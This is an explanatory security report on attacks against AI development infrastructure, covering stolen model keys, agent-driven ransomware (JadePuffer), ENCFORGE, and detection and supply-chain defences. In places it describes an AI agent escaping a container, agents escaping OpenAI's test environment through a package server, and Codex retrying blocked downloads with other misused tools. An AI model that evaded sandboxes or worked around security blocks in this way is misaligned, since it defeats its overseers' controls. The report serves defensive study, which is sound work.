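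CloudSEK traced these incidents to Google keys that many developers had put in public web pages, not to malware. Google's guidance allowed this because the keys only gave access to services such as maps, but some of them later gained access to Gemini. The forum post *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini* gives a first-hand example from a family tyre shop in Brazil that normally paid about $44 a month. In June 2026, its card was charged $7,500 within an hour through a key created for Google Maps in 2021. An attacker who used an infostealer to take a working key from a laptop could run up the same kind of bill.

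The victim's bill is also probably larger than the thief's income. At a hypothetical resale price of one-tenth the official rate, the Mexican startup's $82,314 in usage would bring in about $8,200. The reseller would still profit, because the victim pays for the computing.

Some attackers use the victim's AI system directly. In October 2026, the security company Sekoia described an intruder who stole credentials from a decoy server running Flowise and then tried to misuse its AI agent. Criminals can also use stolen access to run agents for further attacks. Agents use a lot of model time, but a criminal who runs them on someone else's key pays almost nothing.

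### Mining on AI hardware

Attackers can use stolen computing power to mine cryptocurrency. The coins they earn go straight to their own wallets, so they don't need to find buyers for stolen data or model access. Training clusters are attractive targets because they combine many powerful machines. In the ShadowRay campaign, attackers captured a thousand-machine cluster that would have cost about $340 an hour to rent.

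That figure is the price of the machines, not what the miners earned from them. The owner loses computing time and may pay a larger cloud bill. Mining also tends to expose an intruder, since it slows other jobs and uses a lot of electricity. This may be one reason PCPJack's operator left out miners and took only credentials.

An intruder can both run a cryptocurrency miner and steal keys, as the one who attacked the LiteLLM gateway in Microsoft's report did. A company that finds a miner should therefore assume that the attacker has also taken its keys, even if the miner is the only visible damage.

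### JadePuffer's first attack

In late June 2026, an attacker whom the cloud security company Sysdig calls JadePuffer used an AI agent to destroy a company's databases. Sysdig's *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) reconstructs the attack from more than 600 pieces of code that the agent ran.

The agent entered through an exposed server running Langflow by exploiting a flaw that already had a patch. It searched for cloud credentials, cryptocurrency wallets, and keys to OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Gemini. It also found a file store that still had its default password. The store held backups and machine learning files, but the agent mainly targeted files likely to contain credentials.

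The main target was a separate production server running a MySQL database and Nacos, a program that distributes settings to a company's other services. The agent encrypted all 1,342 settings in Nacos and deleted the originals along with their history. It then deleted entire databases and left a ransom note.

Paying the ransom could not have recovered the settings. The agent generated a random encryption key and displayed it once, but never saved it or sent it to the attacker. According to a comment in the agent's code, the agent had copied the databases elsewhere before deleting them, but Clark found no evidence of a copy. The Bitcoin address in the note appears as an example throughout Bitcoin's technical documentation, but it is also a working wallet, so a payment might have gone to the attacker or to a stranger.

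Clark concludes that a language model drove the attack from beginning to end. The best evidence is the attack's speed, since it took 31 seconds to work out why a login had failed and fix the problem. But Clark also told CyberScoop, in *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*, that a person chose the victim and set up the servers. *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026) reports a similar objection from Aaron Walton of the security company Expel, who thinks the operator looks unskilled. The lost key supports Walton's view, because without it the operator can't offer to restore the data in return for a ransom.

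Sysdig has not named the victim, and in early July it knew of no others. It based its account of the damage on the attacker's commands and their results, which are much stronger evidence than a function found in unused malware. The Langflow server may have been a decoy, although Sysdig does not say so. Clark mentions text planted for the attacker to read and a "jail" that captured the attacker's files, both of which would be strange on an ordinary company server. The database server that the agent attacked from the Langflow server appears to have been real.

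### ENCFORGE

JadePuffer returned to the same Langflow server in July with ENCFORGE, a program written to encrypt files across a whole machine. Sysdig's original analysis, *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026), linked the two attacks mainly because both ransom notes gave the same email address.

ENCFORGE encrypts parts of each file with a key made for that run, then encrypts that key with a public key built into the program. Only the attacker's matching private key can decrypt it, so a victim who pays might get the files back, unlike in June. The program has no code for sending data over a network, so it can't steal the files it encrypts.

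The program targets about 180 file types, including model weights in pickle, safetensors and GGUF files, training datasets, and vector indexes. A vector index stores documents as lists of numbers so that an AI system can find passages with similar meanings. The program's help text also suggests adding LoRA adapters, small files that hold the changes made by fine-tuning. This is good evidence that its developer had AI systems in mind.

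ENCFORGE may be better described as general ransomware whose developer took unusual care to include AI files. Clark calls it ransomware built specifically for AI infrastructure, which seems a little strong. Clark's published list names 22 model and data formats, about an eighth of the total, and the program also encrypts Apple office documents. Its Windows code closes Outlook and Word.

#### Did it encrypt anyone's models?

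No victim of ENCFORGE is publicly known. The Hacker News (2026) points out that Sysdig disclosed a single session and did not say how many files were encrypted, although the attacker's last script was supposed to count them.

It isn't clear that ENCFORGE ran. The agent's first attempt to download it failed, and the agent then spent about five and a half minutes writing scripts to break out of Langflow's container and start the program on the host machine. The final script copies ENCFORGE from the folder where the failed download should have put it, but Clark does not explain how it got there. Sysdig obtained its own copy from the attacker's server. If the Langflow server was a decoy, it may also have held no valuable models.

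The destructive switches in SANDWORM_MODE and Mini Shai-Hulud have no known victims either. The best-documented destructive attack among these cases is therefore JadePuffer's in June, which destroyed databases and settings but not models.

### Why a lost checkpoint can cost more than a lost document

Clark estimates that rebuilding a company's fine-tuned model costs $75,000 to $500,000, covering rented graphics processors for several training runs and engineers' time. Clark gives no breakdown, such as the model's size or the number of runs, so nobody else can check the estimate. It also comes from a company that sells protection against such attacks, not from any victim's accounts. The range is plausible for a fine-tuned model but far too low for one of the largest models trained from scratch.

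A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model during or after training. People can rewrite a lost report from memory or from their notes, but nobody can work out a model's billions of numbers that way. They have to run the training again. If the checkpoint is gone, the minimum cost is:

cost of repeated training = number of processors × price per hour × hours since the last surviving copy

Suppose a company trains a model on 64 graphics processors, each costing $3 an hour, and ransomware strikes after two weeks. If no checkpoint survives, the company must repeat all 336 hours, for 64 × $3 × 336 = $64,512. If a checkpoint from the day before survives, it repeats only 24 hours, for $4,608. These invented figures leave out the engineers' wages and any failed experiments, which can cost more than the final run.

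Losing the training data is often worse than losing the model. A company can buy more computing time to retrain a model, but it may have spent months collecting examples and having experts label them. Clark warns that companies often keep this data on the same machine as the model, so one attack could encrypt both. Vector indexes are easier to replace if the original documents survive, because software can rebuild the indexes from them.

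#### When backups solve the problem

An encrypted model can be restored from a backup, because a model is a set of files and an intact copy works as well as the original. Clark writes that encrypted models "cannot be restored", but also recommends keeping backups of them. A company that uses a published model without changing it can download it again. One that has trained only a LoRA adapter needs to back up a comparatively small file.

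Backups don't protect against ransomware if the attacker can alter them. Training machines often share one large storage system, and ransomware with full control of one machine can encrypt everything the machine can change on that system. A backup has to be offline or in storage that blocks changes for a set period. Checkpoints can be very large and a training run may produce many of them, so companies have an incentive to keep only a few copies, all in the same place. They also need to back up the training data and code, as well as the training software's internal state if they want to resume an unfinished run.

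Restoring from a backup does not undo the theft of a private model or dataset, because the attacker still has a copy.

### Has such malware stolen a frontier model?

As of early December 2026, there is no publicly documented case of this kind of malware stealing the weights of a frontier model, one of the most capable models of its time. ShadowRay and the infection of Mistral AI's package made it reasonable to ask whether anyone had copied weights, but neither incident produced evidence that anyone had.

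Size is one obstacle to stealing model weights. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Sending that over a connection of 100 megabits per second takes about 22 hours, compared with less than a second for an API key. Malware on a developer's laptop would also be unlikely to find the full weights there, although it might find credentials that give access to them.

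Model weights may have been stolen even though no case is public. A company that discovered such a theft might keep it secret, and one with poor records might never discover it. Criminals also have easier ways to profit, since a stolen key lets them use a frontier model immediately without the expensive hardware needed to run it. A government or a competitor might value the weights much more, and would have little reason to reveal that it had them.

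## Why is malicious activity hard to see in AI development systems?

To discover a theft, a company needs a record of it and a way to distinguish that record from those of ordinary work. Both are difficult in AI development. Some of the work happens on machines that exist for only a few minutes, so records of it can easily be lost. Much of the rest consists of programs installing packages, reading keys and sending large files over the internet, which an infostealer also does.

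### What defenders can record

A company-managed office laptop is the easiest machine to monitor. Endpoint detection software continuously records which programs ran, what started them, which files they changed and where they connected. Most office workers write documents and read email, so a word processor that opens a command line stands out. The other systems in an AI project are harder to monitor, as this table of typical set-ups shows.

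| System | What defenders can usually record | What is harder to get |
|---|---|---|
| Managed office laptop | Programs, file changes and connections | The contents of encrypted traffic |
| Short-lived container | The same, if the company controls the host machine, plus Kubernetes' log of requests | Anything nobody copied out before the container ended |
| Rented CI runner | The job's own log | Programs, file changes and connections |
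| Notebook session | The kernel's file use and connections | Which user's code caused them |
| GPU machine | Programs and processor load | What the graphics processors are computing |
| Coding assistant | Commands and file changes under the developer's account | Whether the developer or the assistant chose them |

Software on a host machine can watch the containers running there. Elastic, for example, has a rule that raises an alarm when a program in a container reads the token Kubernetes gave it. But a company that rents ready-made CI runners doesn't control the host. GitHub (2026) acknowledges that customers have limited visibility into its runners and that the runners can connect to any address on the internet. After an attack, a customer may be unable to tell what ran or where the data went. In March, GitHub planned to release a live feed of job records and a first public version of a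 firewall for outgoing connections within six to nine months. It planned to add network activity to a later version of the feed.

A notebook runs all its cells in one process, the kernel, which may stay open for hours. If a cell reads an access key and sends it to an outside server, endpoint software may record both events, but it attributes them to the same process that has been loading data. Network monitors add little because the traffic they capture is encrypted.

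A cryptocurrency miner and a training job can both keep a training machine's graphics processors (GPUs) busy for days, so heavy load alone doesn't distinguish them. Operators may also hesitate to install security software where any slowdown costs money. There seem to be no published figures on how many GPU machines run without such software.

#### Thirteen million actions by coding assistants

A coding assistant works under the developer's account, in programs the developer started, so endpoint software cannot distinguish the assistant's actions from the developer's. Elastic's *13 million tool calls* describes how the company had this problem with its own staff and made Cursor run a small script at each step of the assistant's work. The script recorded every command, file read and MCP request. In about two months, it logged over 13 million events from more than 1,100 machines.

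The log records a large amount of ordinary activity that a thief could hide in. Assistants read files about four times as often as they ran commands. They constantly opened files that can contain passwords and keys, because developers keep connection settings there. Elastic's staff used more than 300 different MCP servers, and 86 percent of these had only one or two users. With so many unfamiliar names in use, the false server that SANDWORM_MODE installs would have been hard to notice.

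Such a log can still help once a company knows what activity is normal. Elastic suggests that if a machine usually shows four reads of credential files a day, twenty in an hour from outside the current project should be investigated. But the log omits the user's prompts and the model's reasoning, so a command triggered by hidden text looks the same as one the developer requested. Developers can also edit the log before it leaves their laptop, and malware running with their permissions could do the same. Deleting the entire log would be riskier for the attacker, because it is suspicious when a busy machine stops reporting.

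### Fourteen behaviours, two reliable alarms

The most detailed public test of what endpoint software can detect in this setting comes from CrowdStrike. After Socket disclosed SANDWORM_MODE, the npm worm that delays most of its attack for days, CrowdStrike's engineers investigated 14 of its behaviours and tried to write rules that would detect them. The results were:

- Five behaviours gave no usable signal.
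- Seven gave a signal that was too unreliable to show to customers.
- Two gave a signal reliable enough for a customer alert.

The successful rules checked both which program started an action and what the action affected. Node.js, the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, starts many harmless processes, so an alarm is useful only if Node.js also touches a file or runs a command that has few legitimate uses. For example, a rule could flag a Node.js program that changes the standard scripts Git copies into every new repository, since few developers do this. CrowdStrike does not identify the two behaviours that passed. Red Sky Alliance's *Attackers Are Learning to Live Off the AI Toolchain*, which reproduces a Dark Reading article, says that the usable signals came from malicious package activity, some of the ways the worm stays on a machine, and certain kinds of theft.

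#### What failed

CrowdStrike describes three areas in which the detection rules failed. The worm spreads by changing repositories and publishing packages, which a busy build system also does thousands of times a day, so a rule that flagged every automated publication would flag every release. The worm's destructive switch overwrites and deletes files, as do secure-deletion and build-cleanup programs. The worm also checks whether language models are running on the machine, as many development tools do to see whether one is available.

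In all three cases the software recorded the activity, but the worm left the same records as legitimate tools. CrowdStrike compares this to "living off the land", an older technique in which intruders mostly use programs installed with the operating system instead of bringing their own. It calls the new version "living off the AI toolchain" and doubts that better signatures could easily solve the problem. Coding assistants are designed to run whatever commands a task requires, so there is no short list of things they never do.

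#### Alarms that customers never see

CrowdStrike kept the seven less reliable rules running as silent alerts, which customers don't see. The company's engineers can use the matches to study trends across many customers or combine them with other evidence. If a rule proves accurate enough, CrowdStrike makes its alerts visible.

The company has a practical reason for this policy. ASIS International's *Artificial Intelligence Is the Weapon and the Target, CrowdStrike Report Finds* reports that CrowdStrike's threat hunters receive more than 14 million leads a day and send customers about 36,000 notifications a year:

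14,000,000 × 365 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 142,000 leads for each notification

As with model scanners, real attacks are so rare that most alarms would be false. Keeping detection rules silent avoids these false alarms, but it also means a worm could match several rules on a developer's laptop without the developer's company finding out.

A single reliable alarm is enough to expose an infection, so the result of two in 14 does not mean that CrowdStrike would catch the worm one time in seven. An alarm's value depends mostly on whether it comes before or after the theft. The study covers only one worm and one company's product. Other kinds of inspection did better. For example, Endor Labs' scanner flagged the worm's packages within minutes of publication.

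CrowdStrike sells the product it tested, so it has a reason to present the failures as unavoidable, and it writes that the result is not a "coverage failure". Still, a vendor gains little by publishing a figure as low as two in 14, and CrowdStrike's explanation fits what other companies have found.

### When the installation record has gone

On a developer's machine, SANDWORM_MODE's delay of 48 to 96 hours may be longer than the company keeps records of the malware's installation.

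Suppose that a company keeps detailed records for 72 hours. This period is illustrative, since CrowdStrike gives no measured figure and many companies keep records for longer. Suppose also that the worm is equally likely to wake at any time between 48 and 96 hours. The installation record has gone if the worm wakes after hour 72:

share of cases with no installation record = (96 − 72) ÷ (96 − 48) = 24 ÷ 48 = 50 percent

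In practice nobody investigates at the moment the worm wakes. The last column shows what happens if someone starts a day later.

| Records kept for | Installation record gone when the worm wakes | Gone one day later |
|---|---|---|
| 48 hours | 100% | 100% |
| 72 hours | 50% | 100% |
| 96 hours | 0% | 50% |
| 7 days | 0% | 0% |

If records were kept for seven days, an investigator would have at least 72 hours to examine them after the worm became active. The real worm's waiting time is fixed for each machine, but the times could be spread fairly evenly across many machines.

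Losing the detailed record makes an investigation harder but still possible. The project's list of dependencies may still name the infected package, and the worm leaves its false MCP server in the assistant's settings. The delay hinders automatic detection more than it hinders investigation. A rule that looks for suspicious behaviour within an hour of a package installation will miss this worm even if the company keeps its records for a year.

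Even with the records, an investigator has to find the malicious installation among many. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told CyberScoop that AI agents download dependencies all day long, and that these packages routinely unpack and run themselves. On a CI runner, the worm skips the delay, so the installation and the attack appear close together, but the machine may soon disappear, along with any evidence left on it.

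### Harmless assistants that behave like intruders

Coding assistants also set off rules that security companies wrote to catch attackers. In *When AI agents look like attackers*, Sophos, which sells endpoint detection, examines seven days of records from customers' Windows machines in June 2026. It counted the machines on which an AI agent's activity triggered a rule that blocks the action. Attempts to reach credentials made up 56.2 percent of these cases, and ways of running code another 28.8 percent.

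The most common credential rule detects programs that decrypt passwords and other private data saved in a browser. Sophos traced one case to Claude Code, which was using a popular add-on to control a browser. The add-on decrypted the data so it could work in the user's browser session. Sophos considers this almost certainly harmless but thinks blocking it was right, since an infostealer does the same thing.

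In another case, OpenAI's Codex tried to download Python from its official website using a Windows tool that attackers often misuse. Sophos' software blocked it. Codex tried several variations, then switched to another commonly misused Windows tool, and the software blocked that too. Defenders have long treated such persistence as a sign of a human intruder, because a simple script would have stopped at the first failure.

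Sophos does not say how many machines ran an assistant without triggering an alarm, so its percentages show which alarms assistants cause but not how often. In one case, Cursor tried to place a script where Windows would run it at each login, and Sophos could not tell what the script was for because it did not have the script's contents.

### Stolen files on a site that developers trust

Defenders can also look for stolen data as it leaves, and a large transfer to an unknown server is a good warning sign. Attackers avoid such transfers by sending the data to a site the victim's staff already use. SANDWORM_MODE copies stolen data to private GitHub repositories, and js-logger-pack, an npm package from April 2026, used Hugging Face.

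SafeDep's *Malicious npm Package js-logger-pack Ships a Multi-Platform WebSocket Stealer* traces malware through 23 releases of an npm package between 1 and 15 April. The package was presented as a small library for printing log messages, and it did print them. Hours after it was first flagged, the attacker published the same malware in a differently scrambled form, which a scanner searching for the exact earlier file would have missed. These releases stole passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and keys for OpenAI and Anthropic, and sent some of the larger files to storage at Cloudflare, an internet services company.

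Later releases moved the stolen files to Hugging Face. JFrog, which analysed version 1.1.27, found that the theft worked as follows:

1. During installation, the package started a background process that downloaded the main malware from a public Hugging Face repository. The installation then finished normally.
2. The malware arranged to start again with the machine, recorded keystrokes and copied text, and waited for orders from the attacker's control server.
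3. To steal a file or folder, the attacker sent its location together with a Hugging Face token.
4. The malware compressed the files, uploaded them to a private dataset with Hugging Face's own software library, and reported to the control server that it had finished.

When malware uploads stolen files to Hugging Face, the upload appears in the victim's network records as an encrypted connection to that site. The records normally show the amount of data sent but not the account that received it. Hugging Face can see the account, but it has no reason to think the files are stolen. The size of the upload is also a poor clue, because AI developers often upload models of many gigabytes. The same upload would be much easier to notice if it came from an accountant's laptop. A company could block Hugging Face, but its developers would lose a site they need every day.

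The disguise covered only part of the operation. The control server had its own IP address, unconnected with Hugging Face, and the malware's traffic to it was unencrypted. The malware also used the name MicrosoftSystem64 on every operating system, which would look out of place on a Mac. A defender who checked new programs and their connections had a fair chance of finding it, but checking only for large transfers to unfamiliar sites would probably have missed the theft.

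SafeDep counted 3,726 downloads between 1 and 13 April. The attacker didn't create the Hugging Face repository that supplied the later malware until 19 April, so this count can't show how many people lost files to that malware. Neither company gives a number of victims. The method reappeared in similarly named npm packages described in two OSV reports. *MAL-2026-4199* (2026) describes one, published by May, that led to malware hosted on Hugging Face, and *MAL-2026-7017* describes another, from around the start of July, that sent stolen data there.

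### Elastic's case for watching outcomes

Elastic is more optimistic than CrowdStrike. Writing about the July intrusion at Hugging Face, it argues that its existing rules already watch for the kinds of behaviour the agents used. An attacker may hide behind a trusted program, but at some point has to do something with consequences, and defenders can watch for that. Elastic recommends concentrating on four outcomes:

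- A server program starts a command line, a downloader or a decoding tool.
- A program collects credentials.
- Someone uses those credentials in an unusual way, such as listing every secret in a cluster.
- A new program or an AI tool connects to an unusual address, often after encoding data.

Elastic advises companies to keep these alarms on even when an approved coding assistant triggers them. Elastic also relies on records from outside the infected machine. An intruder who takes over a container may control what happens inside it, but Kubernetes and the cloud provider can still log each request made with the stolen credentials.

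This is a reasonable plan, but Elastic has not shown how well it works. It matched its rules to public accounts of the intrusion and replayed the events with invented data. It does not claim complete coverage and gives no false alarm rate, whereas CrowdStrike rejected rules because ordinary development work would have set them off.

The main difficulty is that harmless software can behave like malware. In Sophos' records, harmless assistants were blocked most often for accessing credentials, which is one of Elastic's four outcomes. Rules based on outcomes would also have trouble detecting SANDWORM_MODE's first theft, because the worm runs in Node.js and reads the file containing the developer's npm token, just as npm does. An upload to Hugging Face wouldn't count as an unusual connection on most AI developers' machines either.

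#### An alarm that settled nothing

In one of Elastic's own cases, outcome rules worked as intended. On 23 July 2026, Elastic's software raised several alarms about a Mac running Claude Code. Elastic found that commands run under Claude Code had sent a username and password to a temporary web address, opened a tunnel that made a program on the Mac reachable from the internet, and set the tunnel to restart automatically. The session had also started with an option that reduces how many actions a person must approve.

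An intruder might do all of this to keep access to the machine, but a developer might also do it to check an advertising dashboard from home, and the commands did request figures for spending and advertisements. Elastic's analysts reconstructed several days of activity and still could not tell which explanation was correct. They recommend keeping such alarms and recording both explanations.

#### Where the two companies disagree

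Elastic's and CrowdStrike's methods are more similar than their conclusions. Both companies look at which program started an action and what it affected, and both accept that a single event often has an innocent explanation. But they studied different attacks, and each can be right about the machines involved. Elastic looked at Hugging Face's workers, which only converted datasets, so a worker that starts a downloader or creates a privileged container is plainly abnormal. CrowdStrike looked at laptops and build systems, where downloading and publishing are normal work.

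CrowdStrike and Elastic disagree mainly about what to do with alarms that are probably false. CrowdStrike doesn't show customers a rule's alarms until the rule is accurate. Elastic wants customers to see them, and offers a language model that groups related alarms to help analysts handle the volume. CrowdStrike's policy may hide a real theft from its victim, while Elastic's may cause analysts to miss the theft among false alarms. A company with experienced analysts can probably make better use of Elastic's approach than one with a single administrator who doesn't check alerts every day.

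CrowdStrike and Elastic also differ on whether enough is known about normal behaviour to start detecting departures from it. CrowdStrike says that the industry is still learning what is normal for MCP servers, changes to assistants' settings and the use of model-provider keys. Elastic already offers a rule for the settings, *Unusual Process Modifying GenAI Configuration File*, which raises a medium-severity alert when something about a change is new, such as the program making it. The rule doesn't need an industry-wide standard, but it might miss a worm running in Node.js on a machine where harmless Node.js tools already edit the same files.

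### Are AI systems monitored worse than ordinary ones?

Many security companies imply that malicious activity is harder to see in AI development systems than in other systems, but no sound comparison seems to exist. The available surveys of AI infrastructure mostly cover performance, and a company can know how busy its graphics processors are without knowing who is using them. Virtana's *AIFO Research Report with Methodology* finds that two-thirds of enterprises run AI infrastructure without reliable performance baselines. *Unlocking Observability in the Era of AI and Application Modernization* (Volk and Marsh, 2026) concludes that the monitoring of AI lags behind its adoption, but it also focuses on performance.

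Detection is weak even in ordinary company systems. Picus Security, which sells simulated attacks for testing defences, ran more than 338 million of them in its customers' systems between January and June 2026 (Underhill, 2026, *Picus Blue Report Reveals Persistent Detection Gaps*). Those systems logged 58 percent of the attacks and raised an alert for only 14 percent, according to SecurityBrief US.

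CrowdStrike's two in 14 is also about 14 percent, but this is a coincidence, and the two figures measure different things. Picus counted how often customers' defences, including badly configured ones, responded. CrowdStrike counted how many of one worm's behaviours skilled engineers could write a reliable rule to detect. The match isn't evidence that AI systems are as well monitored as others, though Picus' result does make it harder to argue that poor detection is unique to AI.

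A fair test would run the same simulated theft on office laptops, CI runners, notebook servers and GPU machines within the same companies, and count the records, alerts and false alarms on each. Until then, the evidence is strongest for CI runners, where GitHub admits the gap, and for coding assistants, where Elastic had no record of the assistants' actions until it built one. For notebooks and GPU machines, the claim is based on how the technology works, not on measurements.

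## Which defences work, and where do they fall short?

Theft from a developer's machine looks so much like ordinary work that defence depends heavily on prevention. A company can keep infected software out, or leave nothing worth stealing where malicious code can reach it.

### Fixed versions with checksums

A lock file lists every package in a project, including indirect dependencies, with an exact version and a checksum for each file. A checksum is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. The installer rejects any downloaded file whose checksum doesn't match. PyPI's incident report on LiteLLM warns that a plain list of version numbers is not a lock file, because it can't show whether a file has been changed.

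Lock files stop a project from automatically installing a new, infected version. A project locked to an older version of LiteLLM would not have installed either of the infected March releases or the one in October.

The lock has to refer to something that nobody can change. In the Trivy attack, users who had requested an old version by its tag still received malware, because the attackers had moved the tags. PyPI therefore recommends that build systems specify the exact commit, which works like a checksum for source code.

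PyPI had a similar gap until July 2026. Someone with a stolen token could add a new file to an old release, and a project that had pinned only the version number might then install it. PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old (PyPI, *Releases now reject new files after 14 days*, 2026). The change inconveniences few people, since only 56 of 15,000 popular projects had added a file for the newest version of Python after that limit.

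PyPI knows of no attack that used this gap, but *Batten Down Your Packages* (Vanderlee and Carrera, 2026), guidance from Google's security teams, says the LiteLLM and telnyx attacks did. PyPI seems right, at least about LiteLLM, because those attackers published new versions.

A project that uses a lock file keeps its dependencies' old flaws until somebody updates the file. The lock file gives no protection during that update, because it records the fingerprint of whatever the developer has just downloaded, infected or not.

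### A waiting period for new releases

A waiting period, often called a cooldown, makes the installer ignore any release younger than a set age. This gives researchers and the registry time to find malware before it reaches the developer's machine.

Take a developer with a three-day wait during the March attack on LiteLLM. The first infected version reached PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March, so the installer would not have considered it before 10:39 on 27 March. PyPI quarantined it 2 hours and 32 minutes after the upload:

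safety margin = 72 hours − 2 hours 32 minutes = 69 hours 28 minutes

A developer who asked for the latest version during the attack would have received an older, clean one.

Most comparable attacks were also short. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructed 12 attacks that used stolen credentials to publish 41 malicious releases in total. The releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. Waiting one day before installing new releases would have kept out 36 of them, and waiting three days would have kept out 40. Waiting seven days would have kept out no more than that, because no release with a known removal time stayed online longer than two and a half days.

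The information on these attacks comes from public write-ups, which may over-represent attacks that were caught quickly. *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) cites a less favourable review by William Woodruff, in which two of ten attacks lasted a week or more.

Official advice on how long to wait is inconsistent. In April 2026, after attackers took over the popular JavaScript package axios, CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise Impacts Axios Node Package Manager* (2026) recommended seven days. Five weeks later, CISA's *Supply Chain Compromises Impact Nx Console and GitHub Repositories* (2026) recommended at least three hours. Three hours would have been just enough for LiteLLM in March but not for telnyx, whose infected release stayed up for 3 hours and 42 minutes. It would also have failed against about half of the releases Santos-Grueiro studied, so seven days is much better advice.

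#### What happens to urgent fixes

Waiting before installing new releases also delays good ones, including security fixes. GitHub's Dependabot and its competitor Renovate, which both propose updates, skip the wait for security fixes by default. But Dependabot recognises a security fix only after an advisory about the flaw is published, according to *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026). A fix released before its advisory is delayed like any other update. Developers who set a wait in the Python installers pip or uv have to override it themselves for urgent fixes, so they also need a way to hear about them.

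A few days' wait may matter less than developers' slowness to update. The same study of Java packages found that many projects adopted security releases very late even with Dependabot, because a developer still has to accept each proposed change.

#### What a wait does not stop

Datadog Security Labs' *Dependency cooldowns* warns that attackers may write malware that stays dormant until the cooldown ends. SANDWORM_MODE already delays most of its attack for days, but Endor Labs' scanner still detected it.

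Waiting before installing a new release works only if someone examines the release in the meantime. In March, the first report about LiteLLM came from a victim whose machine had crashed. If every user had waited, discovery would have depended on scanners and researchers. That can work, as it did in October, when a researcher reported an infected release within half an hour.

Waiting periods also protect only the tools that apply them. In May 2026, an infected version of Nx Console, an extension for the code editor VS Code, reached a GitHub employee's computer, and the attackers used it to copy GitHub's internal repositories. CISA notes that VS Code's automatic updates could deliver the infected extension without any action by the developer. A waiting period set in npm or pip would not have blocked it. Vanderlee and Carrera add that some old package managers silently ignore the waiting-period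 setting.

Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* argues that developers will find ways around a blanket delay, and that tools should instead judge which releases deserve trust. Sonatype sells such a tool. Santos-Grueiro tested a simple version of this approach, an optional check in the package manager pnpm that refuses a release if an earlier one carried stronger evidence of its origin. The check flagged 17 of the 41 malicious releases, while a one-day wait would have kept out more than twice as many.

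The rule also prevented 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages from installing. Fourteen of those failures came from one release, a security fix for the package semver that a maintainer had published by hand. Sonatype may use better signals, but evidence of origin alone could not distinguish a hand-published fix from an attack.

### Private mirrors and installation scripts

A private mirror is a company's own store of packages, from which all its developers and CI runners install. The company can hold each new release there until it is old enough or has passed a scan, so nobody has to configure the wait on every laptop. *Your upstream is not your friend*, by Cloudsmith, which sells such mirrors, notes that a package that passes a scan on Monday may be known as malware by Wednesday. A mirror that rescans its packages can catch it then.

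A mirror can also prolong an attack by serving an infected version after the public registry has deleted it, so CISA tells companies to search their mirrors after an incident. Mirrors don't protect projects that still install directly from PyPI or npm. Somebody also has to run the mirror and handle requests for packages it doesn't yet hold, which is a lot of work for a small team.

Another control stops packages from running code during installation, which is how the js-logger-pack malware and the worms of 2025 started. Version 12 of npm, released in July 2026, blocks installation scripts unless the developer approves them. Some legitimate packages need their scripts, so developers have to maintain a list of exceptions. The control does not stop SANDWORM_MODE, which starts when a program imports the package.

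### Loading models where there is nothing to steal

Choosing safetensors and leaving trust_remote_code off prevents most attacks that run code during loading, and has no drawback for models with common architectures. But some models exist only as pickle or need custom code, and the setting has failed to block code before. Isolation limits the damage when code runs anyway.

A developer can load an unfamiliar model in a container or virtual machine that holds no credentials, has no access to the developer's files and can't open outgoing connections. The ARTEX agent's fake Llama model would have found no keys there and could not have uploaded anything, and a reverse shell would also fail.

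Downloading a model requires a network connection, so it should be a separate step:

1. Download the files without opening them.
2. Copy them to the isolated machine and load the model there.
3. Save the weights in safetensors format and take only that new file out.

Leaving Hugging Face reachable while a model loads would be more convenient, but malware could then send stolen data there. A model that needs its own Python code can't leave isolation this way unless someone has read the code and judged it safe.

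A file that does nothing in an isolated test may still be harmful. Some of the malicious models that Ali and Case tested did nothing because they needed Windows or software that the test machine lacked. Isolation can also fail, as it did when the agents escaped from OpenAI's test environment through a package server. There seem to be no published figures on how many attacks isolation has stopped, so the argument for it is based mainly on how the known malware works.

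A model gateway needs credentials to work, so its owner has to limit what an intruder would gain. Microsoft advises companies to keep the gateway's management pages off the internet, give each team a virtual key with a spending limit, and restrict the gateway's database permissions. It also recommends storing the providers' keys in a managed secret store instead of environment variables, which would have prevented the simplest theft in the case Microsoft investigated. But the gateway has to fetch each key to use it, so an intruder who fully controls the gateway may be able to fetch the keys too.

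### Publishing without a stored token

A worm such as Shai-Hulud spreads using stolen publishing tokens that remain valid for months. GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025) warns that an attacker can hoard these tokens and start a new campaign weeks or months after the theft.

Trusted publishing removes the need to store a publishing token, so an infostealer on the maintainer's laptop has none to steal. When a release job runs, the CI service gives it a signed statement naming the project and the job. The registry checks this statement against the job that the maintainer registered, then issues a short-lived credential.

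PyPI and npm both offer trusted publishing, and Hugging Face added it for models in June 2026, according to *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN* (Hugging Face, 2026). Hugging Face's release notes state that each credential lasts one hour and works for one repository. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook reports that more than 50,000 PyPI projects use trusted publishing and that it accounts for over 20 percent of uploaded files, so most files are still uploaded another way.

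An attacker who gets inside the release job can use the temporary credential immediately. Mini Shai-Hulud began this way in May 2026 in the build system of TanStack, a group of JavaScript libraries. Unit 42 reports that the attackers published 84 malicious package files in six minutes. Santos-Grueiro counted 119 malicious versions of 46 npm packages that attackers had published through the projects' own trusted publishers.

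Companies can make the build system harder to enter. Vanderlee and Carrera recommend CI runners that are discarded after one job and can connect only to approved addresses. In June, GitHub changed a common build step so that, by default, it no longer fetches outsiders' code in jobs that can read a project's secrets. GitHub's firewall for its runners is still a technical preview. According to GitHub, it records outgoing connections but cannot yet block them.

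#### A person who approves each release

With staged publishing, which npm introduced in May 2026, an uploaded package waits in a queue, and nobody can install it until a maintainer approves it with a second proof of identity, such as a security key. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) says the approval requirement also applies to automated releases that use trusted publishing.

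A worm could still fill the queue with infected packages, but it couldn't release them by itself. In the TanStack attack, a maintainer would have had to approve dozens of unexpected releases. Approval protects less when malware enters a planned release, because few people inspect the finished package before approving it. An attacker can also approve a release by tricking a maintainer into giving up the second proof.

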